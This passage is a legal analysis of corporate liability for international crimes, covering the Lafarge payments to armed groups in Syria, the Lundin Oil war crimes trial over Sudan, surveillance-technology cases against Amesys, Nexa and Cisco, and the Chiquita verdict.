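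Other countries set different conditions. Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law gives its courts universal jurisdiction over genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, although prosecutors may decline a case if the suspect is not in Germany and is unlikely to come. In Australia, starting a prosecution for these crimes requires the Attorney-General's written consent. Since 2023, the American war crimes statute has covered foreign suspects found in the United States.

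French law suggests that requiring a prosecutor's approval greatly affects which companies campaigners can pursue. Pascal, Belloubet and Rebut explain in *Corporations Facing the War* that French associations which have existed for at least five years can start criminal proceedings over war crimes and crimes against humanity themselves. In Germany, victims can join a prosecution but not begin one. The French right does not extend to universal jurisdiction cases, which only the prosecutor can bring. Campaigners can therefore start a case against a French company, but they need the prosecutor to bring one against a foreign company with an office in Paris.

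In 2023 Pascal and colleagues counted thirteen French proceedings against companies or their managers for complicity in international crimes and other grave abuses in armed conflicts. Ten had reached an investigating judge, three were still preliminary, and none had produced a final ruling. The thirteen include the case against the cement company Lafarge over its payments to armed groups in Syria. Others have made less progress. Campaigners accused the bank BNP Paribas of financing 80 tons of arms for Hutu militias in Rwanda in 1994, and in April 2021 the Paris prosecutor asked for the case to be dropped. The prosecutor also rejected a complaint accusing the energy company TotalEnergies of complicity in Russian war crimes in Ukraine. In Sweden, prosecutors brought two executives of the oil company Lundin to trial over war crimes in Sudan.

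National courts have convicted companies more easily when prosecutors charged them with breaching trade rules, because the prosecutors did not have to prove that the companies had helped anyone commit a war crime. In February 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Flemish firms that had shipped 168 tons of isopropanol to Syria without export licences. The chemical has many ordinary uses but is also an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin. In December 2021 a Danish court fined the fuel trader Dan-Bunkering and its parent company nearly $4 million for selling 172,000 tons of kerosene for use in Syria through Russian companies, in breach of EU sanctions.

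National courts have an advantage here, because an international court limited to the core crimes could not have heard either case. But a conviction for a missing licence does not establish what happened to the people of Syria and does little for victims. Civil proceedings can do more for them. TRIAL International reports that in 2020 Brazilian prosecutors settled with a company they had accused of complicity in crimes against humanity. The settlement included a public apology and about 36 million reais, partly for compensation and a memorial. In October 2025 an American jury ordered BNP Paribas to pay more than $20 million to Sudanese refugees over atrocities under the government of Omar al-Bashir.

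### Gaps and unwilling governments

Corporate liability for international crimes varies even within the European Union. Italian law makes companies liable only for listed offences, and Pascal and colleagues note that international crimes are not among them. If the freight company were Italian, prosecutors in Rome could charge its director but not the company. French prosecutors could charge the company only if they found grounds for jurisdiction. Businesses can consider these differences when they decide which subsidiary will sign a risky contract and where to register that subsidiary.

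The home state may also not want to prosecute. It may own the company, depend on its taxes or buy its products for its own army. If the company's equipment helped that army to commit crimes, a trial would also expose the government's role. Under the principle of complementarity, the ICC can step in when a state is unwilling to prosecute an individual, but it cannot do so against a company. Another state may have jurisdiction, but its prosecutors might have to investigate a company whose records and managers are in a country that refuses to help them.

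The planned convention would make evidence easier to obtain. Draft Article 14 requires states to assist investigations of legal persons as fully as their own laws and agreements allow, and it bars them from refusing on grounds of bank secrecy. Australia's *Proposals for Amendments to the International Law Commission's Draft Articles* leaves the article's wording on companies unchanged. An investigator in Paris could ask another member for the freight company's account records even if that country did not hold companies criminally liable, though its own law might limit what it handed over.

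The convention would do less about states that are unwilling to act. According to Raman, only Portugal and the Nordic countries drafted plans for a body to monitor compliance. Nine states led by Belgium want the International Court of Justice to have compulsory jurisdiction, so that one member could sue another for breaking the treaty. Switzerland's *Proposals for Amendments to the Draft Articles* would have the same effect. But a state sued for failing to make its companies liable could answer that it had not thought such liability appropriate. Compulsory jurisdiction would therefore be of little use against that state unless the paragraph on companies also changed.

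Some governments want to restrict what other countries' courts can do. Egypt wants the preamble to rule out national jurisdiction beyond a state's borders, which, read literally, would exclude trials for crimes committed abroad. China proposes a clause stating that nothing in the convention authorizes a state to exercise jurisdiction in another state's territory. Clauses like China's usually prevent foreign police from operating in a country without its permission, but do not stop foreign courts from trying crimes committed there. Switzerland, by contrast, wants the preamble to endorse universal jurisdiction.

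National cases over international crimes are concentrated in Europe, as TRIAL International's count of active countries showed. One exception is Argentina, where a court in December 2018 convicted two former managers of a Ford plant over the kidnapping and torture of 24 employees during the 1976–1983 dictatorship, though Ford itself was not convicted. The complaint that Europeans are judging Africans has less force when the defendant is a European company and the victims are African or Syrian.

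This concentration is a problem in the case of companies because it leaves out many of Europe's competitors. Van Sliedregt lists Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Lebanon and China among the home countries of firms that extract resources in Africa. If prosecutions in Europe lead a Dutch mining company to leave a conflict zone, a company from a country without such prosecutions can buy the mine and keep paying the same militia.

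## What the Lafarge prosecutions show

The French company Lafarge kept its cement plant in northern Syria running after civil war reached it, and paid the armed groups that controlled the surrounding roads. Three criminal cases followed, one in the United States and two in France. Lafarge pleaded guilty in the American case, and a Paris court convicted it in April 2026, both times for supporting terrorist groups. The third case, a French investigation for complicity in crimes against humanity, is the only one that concerns a core crime, and it has not reached trial.

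### The plant and the payments

Lafarge acquired the unfinished plant around the start of 2008, when it took over an Egyptian cement producer. The plant was at Jalabiya, 30 kilometres south of the Turkish border and 80 kilometres from Raqqa, where Islamic State later declared its caliphate, according to the trade magazine Global Cement (2026). Lafarge spent about $680 million on the plant, which opened in 2010. A Syrian subsidiary, Lafarge Cement Syria, owned it and employed the workers. The parent company in Paris held 98.7 percent of the subsidiary through other companies.

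The war began in 2011. The next year Lafarge moved its foreign managers to Egypt, and they ran the plant from there while the Syrian staff kept working. The staff lived in company housing in the town of Manbij and had to pass checkpoints, at the risk of extortion and kidnapping. Islamic State seized the plant on 19 September 2014. The staff escaped in suppliers' vehicles because the company had not provided enough of its own.

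*16e chambre correctionnelle* (2026), the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's summary of its April judgment, lists several ways money reached the armed groups. The subsidiary made "security" payments so that staff and materials could travel, some with passes in Islamic State's name. It paid intermediaries and bought from suppliers under the groups' control, and its customers paid tolls. The court put the total at €5,593,897, shared among Islamic State, the al-Qaeda affiliate Jabhat al-Nusra and a third Islamist group, Ahrar al-Sham.

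Published totals of Lafarge's payments to armed groups differ because they cover different recipients. An internal inquiry after Lafarge's merger with the Swiss company Holcim found payments of about $15.6 million, including money for the Free Syrian Army and Kurdish forces. American prosecutors counted only the $5.92 million paid to Islamic State and al-Nusra.

### The complaint of 2016

A Syrian news site, Zaman al-Wasl, published the first reports in February 2016, and *Le Monde* followed in June. On 15 November 2016, eleven former employees filed a criminal complaint in Paris together with two campaign groups, the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) and Sherpa. According to TRIAL International's *Lafarge SA, Bruno Lafont and others*, the French finance ministry had complained two months earlier, but only about suspected purchases of Syrian oil in breach of an EU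 embargo. Without the November complaint, the matter might have remained a sanctions case.

On 28 June 2018 investigating judges charged Lafarge itself with financing terrorism, breaching an embargo, endangering its workers' lives and complicity in crimes against humanity. French judges can bring such charges during an investigation if there is serious or consistent evidence that the suspect probably took part in the crime, and they decide later whether to order a trial. A criminal court can try terrorism financing, but crimes against humanity go to an assize court, which handles the most serious offences. In October 2024 the judges sent the financing and embargo charges for trial and continued to investigate the complicity charge.

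| | United States | Paris criminal court | French investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation | Conspiring to provide material support to terrorist organizations | Financing terrorism and breaching sanctions | Complicity in crimes against humanity |
| Against | Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary | Lafarge and eight people | Lafarge |
| Result | Guilty plea, October 2022 | Convictions, April 2026, under appeal | Charge since 2018, no trial |
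| Penalty on the company | $777.78 million | €1.125 million, plus a joint fine of €4.57 million | None |

An appeal court annulled the complicity charge against Lafarge in 2019, but a 2021 ruling reversed that decision. Some reports confuse the two French cases. Global Cement states that Lafarge faced charges only for financing terrorism and breaching an embargo. Bradic (2026), in *French Cement Giant Lafarge Convicted of Financing Terrorism in Syria*, writes that judges set aside the complicity charge after the 2021 ruling, but later writes that the investigation into it continues.

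### The American guilty plea

Lafarge and its subsidiary pleaded guilty in a federal court in Brooklyn on 18 October 2022. The judge sentenced them the same day to probation, fines of $90.78 million and forfeiture of $687 million. American prosecutors had never before charged a company with providing material support to terrorist organizations.

The Justice Department's *Lafarge Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Provide Material Support* describes payments that are hard to see as only a way to keep workers safe. Executives agreed to pay Islamic State 750 Syrian pounds for every ton of cement sold, and in return expected it to block or tax cheaper Turkish cement. In July 2014 an executive who reported directly to the chief executive wrote that Lafarge was "ready to share the 'cake,' if there is a 'cake'", by which he meant profit.

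The executives also tried to hide the arrangement. Many used private email addresses, and intermediaries submitted invoices for services they had not performed. Customers paid Islamic State directly and got the money back as a discount on their cement. In August 2014, the UN Security Council called on states to prohibit business with Islamic State and al-Nusra. Two months later, the executives had an intermediary sign an agreement ending his services and backdated it to 18 August, shortly after the UN resolution.

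The forfeiture was almost ten times the subsidiary's sales of about $70 million during the conspiracy, so it took far more than the company had earned. It also fell largely on people who had nothing to do with the crime. Lafarge had merged with Holcim in July 2015, and many of the merged group's shareholders had never owned Lafarge shares. The Justice Department criticises Holcim for failing to examine the Syrian business before or after the merger, which is a reason to blame its managers but not its small investors.

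No executive was a defendant in Brooklyn. TRIAL International cites media reports that Lafarge's chair told the court that former executives had knowingly agreed to the payments. Van der Wilt had warned of this kind of outcome, in which only the company is guilty. Three and a half years after the plea, however, French judges convicted four of the executives over the same payments.

### The Paris judgment of 13 April 2026

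The Paris court heard the case in November and December 2025 and found all nine defendants guilty on every count they faced.

| Defendant | Position | What the court found | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno Lafont | Chairman and chief executive of Lafarge | Allowed the plant to continue, knowing precisely that this meant financing terrorist groups | Six years, €225,000 |
| Christian Herrault | Deputy managing director | Monitored, steered and approved the payments | Five years, €225,000 |
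| Bruno Pescheux | Head of the subsidiary until 2014 | Decided on payments, made them and disguised them in the accounts | Five years, €225,000 |
| Frédéric Jolibois | His successor | The same | Three years, two of them suspended, €80,000 |
| Jacob Waerness and Ahmad Al Jaloudi | Successive security managers | Assessed the armed groups, advised managers and checked that payments took effect | 18 months and two years |
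| Firas Tlass and Amro Taleb | Intermediaries | Distributed the money locally | Seven years and three years |
| Lafarge | Parent company | Guilty through its organs or representatives | €1,125,000 |

The defendants argued that the groups had extorted the money. The judges found no sign of this in the many emails they examined. They held that Lafarge could have closed the plant once it knew what the groups were demanding, and that it had gained from the arrangement. The defendants also argued that the French state had wanted Lafarge to stay in Syria for intelligence or diplomatic reasons. The court found that nobody had asked the company to stay, and that such a request would not have been a defence.

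None of the defendants shared the groups' ideology, but the offence does not require this. The person paying need only know that the recipients will use the money for terrorism, even if no attack follows. *Jugement Lafarge* (2026), a commentary by the French business law firm Gide, calls this definition contestable. It also complains that the court reduced the mental element to nothing, which goes too far, since the court required knowledge and found it. Its criticism of how the judges inferred that knowledge, partly from press coverage of atrocities, is stronger. Knowing that a group is terrorist is not quite the same as knowing what it will do with a particular payment. The gap was small with Islamic State, but it would be wider with a group that also ran hospitals or schools.

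The company's fine was the legal maximum, but it came to about a fifth of what the company had paid the groups and less than 2 percent of the plant's sales in the period. Lafarge and the four executives must also jointly pay €4.57 million for breaching sanctions. Holcim's shares opened 0.7 percent higher the next morning, according to Global Cement. The fine was clearly too small to worry investors, although a single day's trading proves little, particularly when they had long expected a verdict. The fine was hardly the "dissuasive" penalty that the Ljubljana–The Hague Convention would require for companies.

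### No compensation for the former employees

About 190 former employees asked to join the case as civil parties, which would have allowed them to claim damages. The court praised their testimony but declared their claims inadmissible. Under existing case law, financing terrorism harms only the general interest, so no individual can be its direct victim. Claims by victims of the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015 failed for the same reason. The court accepted seven associations, including Sherpa and ECCHR, as civil parties and referred their claims for damages to a specialised court.

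Unlike the militia leader Katanga, Lafarge could have paid its victims, but the choice of offence ruled out compensation. The easiest charge to prove may therefore be the least useful to victims. *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) quotes the employees as saying that after ten years they still had neither compensation nor recognition, and would keep demanding both.

### The appeal

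All nine defendants appealed, so none of the convictions is final. Lafont and Herrault were imprisoned straight from the courtroom, but the Cour d'appel de Paris released them on bail six weeks later, on 26 May, and barred them from leaving mainland France. In *Demandes de mise en liberté dans le dossier de financement du terrorisme* (2026), the court explains that their appeals had turned their imprisonment into pre-trial detention, which French law allows only when less restrictive measures are not enough. The appeal judges will re-examine the whole case. Global Cement reported at the time of their release that a hearing was expected within a few months.

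### How executives' decisions became the company's

Lafarge's lawyers argued that a separate company in Syria made the payments. To convict the parent company, the judges had to trace the decisions to its own organs or representatives in Paris.

*An unprecedented verdict* (Kiefer and Lavite, 2026) describes the judges' reasoning. Kiefer works for Sherpa and Lavite for ECCHR, organizations that brought the complaint. By their account, the judges first looked at who actually ran the subsidiary. One executive had called it a "paper structure", it depended entirely on loans from within the group, and Lafarge made its strategic decisions. The judges concluded that the parent had effective control in daily practice as well as through its shares.

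The judges then treated the four executives as organs or representatives of Lafarge, so their acts counted as the company's own. Pescheux and Jolibois ran the payments, and Herrault supervised them and took part in the negotiations. Lafont was Herrault's direct superior and the only person with the power to close the plant. The judges concluded from this that he must have known of the payments and approved them.

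The last step is an inference from Lafont's position, and the defence may well attack it on appeal. The Lebanon tribunal's appeal judges rejected an inference about knowledge in Karma Al Khayat's case. But even if the judges in the Lafarge appeal acquitted Lafont, they could uphold the company's conviction if they found that Herrault had approved the payments as its representative.

Gide thinks the court interpreted broadly when a parent company is liable for a foreign subsidiary. Its clients include the sort of multinational that would face this liability, while Kiefer and Lavite's organizations would benefit from a broad rule. On the facts both sides report, the result is less radical than either suggests. The judges held Lafarge responsible because they found that its own senior managers had committed the offence, not merely because it owned the subsidiary. This is an ordinary use of the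 derivative model.

### Complicity without sharing the killers' aim

The ruling with the widest reach came from France's highest criminal court five years before the Paris verdict. In November 2019 an appeal court had annulled the charge of complicity in crimes against humanity. It accepted that Lafarge had followed events closely and that there was enough evidence that Islamic State had committed such crimes near the plant, including the execution of a 15-year-old boy for blasphemy and of 400 young men at Tabqa. But because the company had paid to keep its plant running, the judges found no intention to be associated with the killings. In effect they had applied a purpose standard similar to the one in the Rome Statute.

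The Court of Cassation's *Decision* (2021), dated 7 September, reversed this. Under the general article on complicity in the French Criminal Code, an accomplice is anyone who "knowingly" helps another person prepare or carry out a crime. The judges held that the same rule applies to crimes against humanity. The perpetrators of these crimes must be carrying out a concerted plan against a group of civilians, but an accomplice need not belong to the criminal organization, support its plan or even approve of the murders.

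An accomplice must know that the main perpetrators are committing, or will commit, a crime against humanity, and that his help makes it easier. The judges relied on their own 1997 decision about the Nuremberg Charter in the case of Maurice Papon, an official of France's wartime Vichy government who had helped to deport Jews. They added that a stricter test would leave many accomplices unpunished, even though "the multiplication of such acts" makes crimes against humanity possible. This argument would be weak on its own, because courts must read criminal law strictly, but the word "knowingly" in the article supports the same result.

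Applying the test to Lafarge, the judges held that knowingly paying several million dollars to an organization "whose purpose is purely criminal" was enough for complicity. The company's wish to stay in business was irrelevant because it was only a motive. Under the French rule, a landlord who rents a cellar to a gang, knowing that it will torture prisoners there, is an accomplice even if he wants only the rent.

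The phrase "purely criminal" limits this reasoning. Almost any money given to Islamic State furthered its criminal purpose, so the judges did not need to trace a particular payment to a particular killing. A national army also has lawful tasks. Someone who sells it trucks or software could still be an accomplice under the general test, but a prosecutor would have to show that the seller knew of the crimes and knew that the goods would make them easier to commit.

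The judges also said that the test applies to companies as well as people, because the article on complicity does not distinguish between accomplices. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), this was the first time the court had applied the rules on corporate complicity to grave international crimes. The judges said less about how a company comes to know something. They referred to minutes of weekly security meetings that kept "Lafarge" informed, without naming the executives who read them. That was enough for a charge, but to convict, a court would have to identify an organ or representative who had the knowledge.

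### What the 2024 ruling decided

In May 2022 the Paris appeal court reinstated the complicity charge, and Lafarge challenged it again. The Cour de cassation's *Chambre criminelle — 16 janvier 2024* (2024) left the charge in place. TRIAL International's statement that the court "confirmed" the charge is correct about the outcome, but the judges did not reconsider what complicity means. Lafarge had argued that French courts had no jurisdiction over the alleged complicity. The judges replied that Lafarge had lost this point in 2019 and had not contested it in its first appeal, so it was too late to raise it again. The 2021 ruling therefore remains the authority on what knowledge complicity requires, and the court has never decided the jurisdiction question.

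The same ruling ended the charge of endangering the workers. That offence requires a deliberate breach of a specific safety duty, and the judges held that the duty must come from French law. The workers were employed in Syria, so Syrian law governed their contracts unless those contracts had closer links with France. The appeal court had pointed to Lafarge's control over its subsidiary, including its handling of security at the plant. The judges held that this control concerned the relationship between the two companies and did not connect the workers' contracts to France.

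Lafarge's control over its subsidiary thus helped to convict it of financing terrorism, but was not enough to make it legally responsible for the safety of the subsidiary's workers. With the charge over their safety gone and their claims in the financing case inadmissible, the employees' main remaining hope of compensation in a French criminal court is the complicity investigation. Völkerrechtsblog's *You Can't Hide, You Can't Run* (2026) reports that this investigation was still open in June 2026.

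### How far the precedent goes

If the Paris convictions survive the appeal, they will settle some of the practical doubts that delegates raised in Rome. A court tried a multinational and its former chief executive together and sentenced each separately. The conflict of interest that worried Sweden's delegate hardly arose, because the executives had left and Lafarge belonged to a group whose new managers had little reason to protect them. That conflict would be harder to avoid if the chief executive were still in office.

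The convictions do not establish that a company has been complicit in a core crime. *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* expects the judgment to become a benchmark for corporate criminal liability. It may become one for terrorism financing, but to prove complicity, prosecutors would also have to show that Islamic State committed crimes against humanity, that someone whose knowledge counts as Lafarge's was aware of them, and that the payments helped. The Paris judges found that the money had let the groups arm themselves and train fighters who committed atrocities. An assize court could use the same evidence but would have to reach its own conclusions.

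The evidence was also unusually good. Payments to one intermediary had their own account, labelled "representation fees", and the emails recorded what managers wanted in return. Minutes from 12 September 2013 describe Islamist groups blocking the roads and note that it was becoming "increasingly difficult to operate" without negotiating with them, directly or indirectly. They also acknowledge that the United States and international organizations classed these networks as terrorist. No single employee in the air freight example knew all the facts, whereas the minutes of this one Lafarge meeting recorded the danger, the identity of the groups and the prospect of dealing with them.

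## What the Lundin trial and cases against technology suppliers show

Swedish prosecutors have got further with a core crime than French investigators have in the Lafarge case. They brought two oil executives to trial for complicity in war crimes in Sudan. The trial ended on 28 May 2026. On 30 October, the Stockholm District Court (Stockholms tingsrätt) postponed its judgment from 3 December to 17 February 2027 because the judges had not finished drafting it, according to Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026). The judges' reasoning on intent and causation will not be public until then, but the charges and Swedish law show what they have to decide.

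### The charges against Lundin and Schneiter

Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter held senior posts at Lundin Oil, a Swedish company, and later became its chairman and chief executive. The company was looking for oil in Block 5A, in what is now South Sudan, during a civil war. Prosecutors charged both men in November 2021 with complicity in grave war crimes between 1999 and 2003, alleging that Sudan's army and allied militias attacked civilians to win control of the area for oil exploration. Soldiers allegedly bombed people from transport planes, shot at them from helicopters, and burned villages and crops.

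The prosecutors argue that the executives demanded that the army secure the area, although they understood, or did not care, that it would fight unlawfully. Nobody accuses them of planning these attacks. The prosecutors want ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter. Both men deny the charges. Per E Samuelson, one of the defence lawyers, said that anything but a full acquittal would be unthinkable (Johansson, 2026, *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*).

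Schneiter is Swiss and does not live in Sweden, but the Swedish Supreme Court ruled in November 2022 that he could stand trial there because the case was sufficiently connected to the country. A home state can therefore prosecute foreign managers of its companies, which helps when a multinational's executives come from several countries.

### Intent and causation under Swedish law

The case would probably fail under the Rome Statute's purpose standard, since an oil company wants oil and has no interest in burned villages as such. Swedish law requires less, because a person can act intentionally by seeing a risk and being indifferent to whether it comes about. For example, someone who sets fire to a barn can be guilty of murder if they suspect that a tramp is asleep inside, don't care either way, and the tramp dies.

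This is also a lower standard than the knowledge that the Court of Cassation required in the Lafarge case. If the Stockholm judges convict the executives for indifference, suppliers will face a greater legal risk in Sweden than in France. But the judgment would be a weaker precedent elsewhere, because courts that require knowledge or purpose could not simply adopt it.

Under the Swedish Penal Code, anyone who furthers a crime "by advice or deed" is an accomplice, even if the crime would have happened without their help. The defence can argue that Sudan's government was at war anyway and had its own reasons to want the oilfields. That would not be a complete answer, since a government with its own reasons can still act partly because an oil company asks it to. But the prosecutors must still connect what the executives asked for with what the army did. A request to secure a particular road,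 followed by an offensive along it, would be far better evidence than a general wish for protection.

The judges also have to decide whether the attacks were war crimes. This means determining, more than twenty years later, whether soldiers in a civil war were aiming at civilians or at rebels among them, and whether the soldiers used more force than the target justified. No court has convicted the soldiers or their commanders, so the judges have to decide these questions in the trial of two businessmen.

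### What Sweden wants from the company

Under Swedish law, only human beings can commit crimes. A court can impose a corporate fine on a business when someone commits an offence in the course of its activities, but the Penal Code treats the fine as a consequence of the crime, not a punishment. In the Lundin case, prosecutors have asked for a fine of 3 million kronor, the most the law allowed at the time of the events. They have also asked the court to confiscate about 2.4 billion kronor, which they base on the company's profit from selling its Sudanese business in 2003.

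The two executives risk prison and the stigma of a war crimes conviction, while the company risks only its money. This is close to what Weigend recommends, because the court can take the company's profit without finding it morally guilty. Claiming profits also avoids the low maximum fines that limited Lafarge's penalty in Paris, because the amount claimed rises with the profits.

However, if the judges find that neither executive committed a crime, they will have no basis for taking the money on these charges. Swedish prosecutors have not argued that the company as a whole knew things that its managers did not.

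In 2022 the company transferred its oil and gas business to the Norwegian firm Aker BP and became Orrön Energy, a much smaller producer of renewable power. The liability stayed with Orrön. At the Rome Conference, Sweden's delegate, Bergman, had asked what would happen if a company closed down to escape responsibility. Orrön did not close down, and there were commercial reasons for the sale. But people who recently bought its shares to invest in wind farms could now lose money over an oil deal from 2003.

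### The length and cost of the trial

The trial lasted 243 days, according to *Advokater i Lundin-målet har fått miljoner* (Stenlund, 2026). The state has paid the victims' lawyers millions of kronor in advance, and they may have to return some of it when the court sets their final fees.

The defence cost far more. *Nu kommer nästa miljonnota i Lundinmålet* (Andersen, 2026) puts its bill at up to 800 million kronor for about a decade's work. An earlier headline on the same news site put it at 500 million, which is still about €45 million, or nearly a quarter of the ICC's annual spending on all its cases. If the court acquits the two men, they can ask the state to repay their reasonable defence costs, so Swedish taxpayers may have to pay for both sides.

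Andersen calls the Lundin trial the most extensive in Swedish legal history. Few countries could afford another like it, and prosecutors who watched it might well prefer to charge the next company with breaking sanctions. An international court would either need a much larger budget or have to choose its cases strictly.

### Amesys and Nexa

Lundin Oil allegedly asked an army for protection, and Lafarge paid for safe passage. A company that makes software for a police force or army helps it by supplying a tool. The cases against sellers of surveillance technology are therefore the closest precedents for AI developers. Of the criminal cases, the one against the French company Amesys is the furthest along.

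TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* reports that in 2007 Amesys signed a contract to sell Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya equipment for intercepting communications and analysing the data. In October 2011 two campaign groups, France's Ligue des droits de l'Homme and the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), filed a complaint in Paris accusing the company and its managers of complicity in torture. The groups could start this case themselves because the rule that only the French prosecutor can start universal jurisdiction cases covers the core crimes but not torture.

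They needed that right because the prosecutor found insufficient grounds for an investigation in March 2012. An investigating judge opened one two months later, and the Paris appeal court let it continue. Libyan victims joined the case in 2013. They told the judges how the security services had monitored their communications, then identified, arrested and tortured them, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France judicial investigation opened regarding Nexa Technologies surveillance equipment sale*. Dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services came to light in 2016 and reportedly showed extensive use of the Amesys equipment against opponents.

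Judges charged the company, two executives and two employees in summer 2021. In November 2022 the appeal court upheld the charges against the company and the executives but annulled those against the employees. The result resembles that of the Zyklon B trial, in which the British court acquitted only the technician, though the French judges may have had different reasons.

No trial court has tested the evidence or heard the defence in full, so it was premature for FIDH to say after the decision that surveillance companies could "no longer hide behind an alleged ignorance" of what their products do to civilians. Amesys said in 2011 that its contract covered only a few thousand internet lines and dated from a time when Western governments were repairing relations with Gaddafi.

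The investigation has been slow since then. In 2023 the judges refused requests from both the prosecutor and the defence for further inquiries, but the appeal court ordered them to carry out some of these. The judges have also appointed a technical expert. In April 2025, more than thirteen years after the complaint, TRIAL International still listed the company and the two executives as charged, with no trial ordered.

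In the second French case, Nexa Technologies, a company run by former Amesys executives, sold a system named Cerebro to the Egyptian government of Abdel Fattah al-Sisi. The complaint followed a July 2017 article in the magazine *Télérama*, which reported that Amesys had changed its name and shareholders to sell to the Egyptians. Judges charged four executives in the two investigations in June 2021 and extended the inquiry to sales to Saudi Arabia, according to FIDH's *Surveillance & torture in Egypt & Libya* (2021). That October they charged Nexa with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French technology firm Nexa indicted* (2021).

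In December 2022, a month after upholding the main Amesys charges, the same appeal court threw out the charges over Egypt. VOA's *Spyware Charges Against French Company Dropped* explains that the court did not close the case, so the investigating judges could continue their work. A 2024 review published by FIDH reports that the judges had since heard a key witness on the alleged use of the technology against Egyptian opponents. Nexa and its managers currently face no charges over the sale.

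The two cases involve similar products and some of the same people, but their outcomes differ, most likely because only one of the customers has lost power. After Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, its files became available and its victims could speak more freely. Sisi's government is still in power and has no reason to show French judges whom it monitored. If this explanation is right, a supplier is safer from prosecution while its customer stays in power.

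### *Cisco v. Doe*

The American case against Cisco, which makes network equipment, also concerned a government that is still in power. Followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued Cisco and two of its executives in 2011. They alleged that Cisco had helped build the Golden Shield, a national system for monitoring the internet, and that Chinese officials had used it to find, detain and torture them. They accused Cisco of aiding seven violations of international law, including torture and crimes against humanity.

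No court ever tested these allegations. A district court dismissed the case in 2014, an appeals court revived it in 2023, and the Supreme Court ended it on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for a six-justice majority, held that judges may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, the 1789 law at issue in *Kiobel* and *Jesner*. She reasoned that creating such rights is Congress's job and that these suits always affect foreign policy. By eight votes to one, the Court also rejected the claim against the two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act. It held that the act, which covers anyone who "subjects" a person to torture, does not cover those who only help.

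AP's *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026) describes the decision as a ruling that American courts are the wrong forum. That is the practical effect, although Congress could still pass a law letting such victims sue. The majority did not decide whether Cisco had done what the claimants alleged, or whether a company can be an accomplice under international law. According to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, Cisco did not dispute that international law recognises liability for aiding these violations. Like *Jesner*, the ruling is therefore poor evidence that international law does not bind companies.

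Foreign victims lose a legal option that was always limited. Sotomayor cites a study that counted about 300 suits under the statute up to 2022, of which 52 succeeded. Barrett noted that others had led to large settlements. Three weeks after the ruling, the military contractor CACI was already relying on it in an appeal against a $42 million verdict over torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* argues that American companies are now freer to help with repression abroad. They are less exposed to civil claims by foreigners, but the ruling does not change export controls or the federal criminal statutes on genocide and war crimes, which prosecutors could still use against a company.

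### Comparing the technology cases

Four facts matter most when a court decides whether a technology supplier is an accomplice: whether the supplier adapted the product to the crime, what it knew about the user, whether it kept supporting the product, and whether anyone can connect the product to particular victims. Because no charges stand against Nexa, the useful comparison is between Amesys and Cisco. Everything in the table is either an allegation or evidence that no trial court has weighed.

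| | Amesys in Libya | Cisco in China |
|---|---|---|
| Customization | Equipment made for interception, usable against anyone | A system that analysed patterns of Falun Gong internet use in order to identify followers |
| Knowledge of the user | A contract directly with Gaddafi's government | Executives met Chinese leaders; internal files repeated party propaganda about Falun Gong |
| Continuing support | Charges cover 2007 to 2011, beyond the date of the sale | Engineers in California maintained, upgraded and expanded the system |
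| Link to victims | Testimony from Libyans; dozens of security service documents | Claimants say interrogators used Golden Shield data about them and their families |

Customization matters because most products, including Zyklon B and the isopropanol shipped to Syria, have lawful uses. A police force can use interception equipment to catch kidnappers. A system designed to recognise one religious group has far fewer innocent explanations, so its design is evidence of what the seller knew. The claimants said Cisco's marketing in China promoted its technology for the "douzheng", or violent struggle, against Falun Gong. Proof of this might have satisfied even the Rome Statute's purpose standard, which suppliers' conduct almost never meets. Cisco denies the allegations and has long said it sells the same equipment in China as elsewhere.

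A prosecutor can more easily show that a supplier knew its customer's general record than that it knew how the customer would use the equipment. Anyone who sold to Gaddafi in 2007 knew that his government had a record of torture. But Libya, unlike Islamic State in the Lafarge ruling, was not a "purely criminal" organization, so a prosecutor would have to show that the people at Amesys knew that Libya's security services were torturing opponents and that the equipment would help them do it. Evidence of meetings with the officials who would use the system would help, because those officials might have explained what they wanted it for.

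Continuing support can make up for weak evidence about the original sale. Suppose a company sells a monitoring system in January, believing that the police want it for fraud cases. In March newspapers report that the police are using it to find people whom they then torture, and in April the company, having read the reports, installs an upgrade. The sale may have been innocent, but the upgrade is a new act of help, given with knowledge of the torture reports. The claimants made this argument possible against Cisco by alleging that its engineers kept improving the Golden Shield, and that it later supplied a video system which, with facial recognition, became a main way of identifying followers at protests. Software companies usually stay in contact with their customers for years, so a prosecutor can examine more of their conduct than that of a manufacturer that ships a crate of rifles and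 never hears from the buyer again.

The link to victims is the hardest to prove. Showing that a government owned a surveillance system and tortured people is not enough, because the police might have found a particular victim through an informer. Ideally, a prosecutor would have a record of the system flagging that person, followed by an arrest order that relied on it. Such records belong to the government that committed the torture. The Falun Gong claimants could describe what interrogators seemed to know about their relatives. This is suggestive, but the interrogators might have had other sources. The Libyan files are much better evidence, but the French judges still wanted a technical expert.

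The link between product and victim is better documented in the Libyan case. The allegations of tailoring and long-term support are stronger against Cisco, but American courts will now never hear the evidence for them. Neither case establishes how much a seller has to know, or how closely its product has to be tied to a victim, for the seller to be liable. Both cases began in 2011, and in fifteen years neither has produced a judgment on the facts.

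### The Chiquita verdict

The families who sued the banana company Chiquita did get a judgment on the facts. Chiquita paid about $1.7 million to the AUC, a Colombian paramilitary group, between 1997 and 2004. In 2007 it pleaded guilty in the United States to dealing with a designated terrorist organization and paid a $25 million fine, none of which went to the families of people the AUC had killed. In June 2024 a federal jury in Florida awarded the plaintiffs about $38 million.

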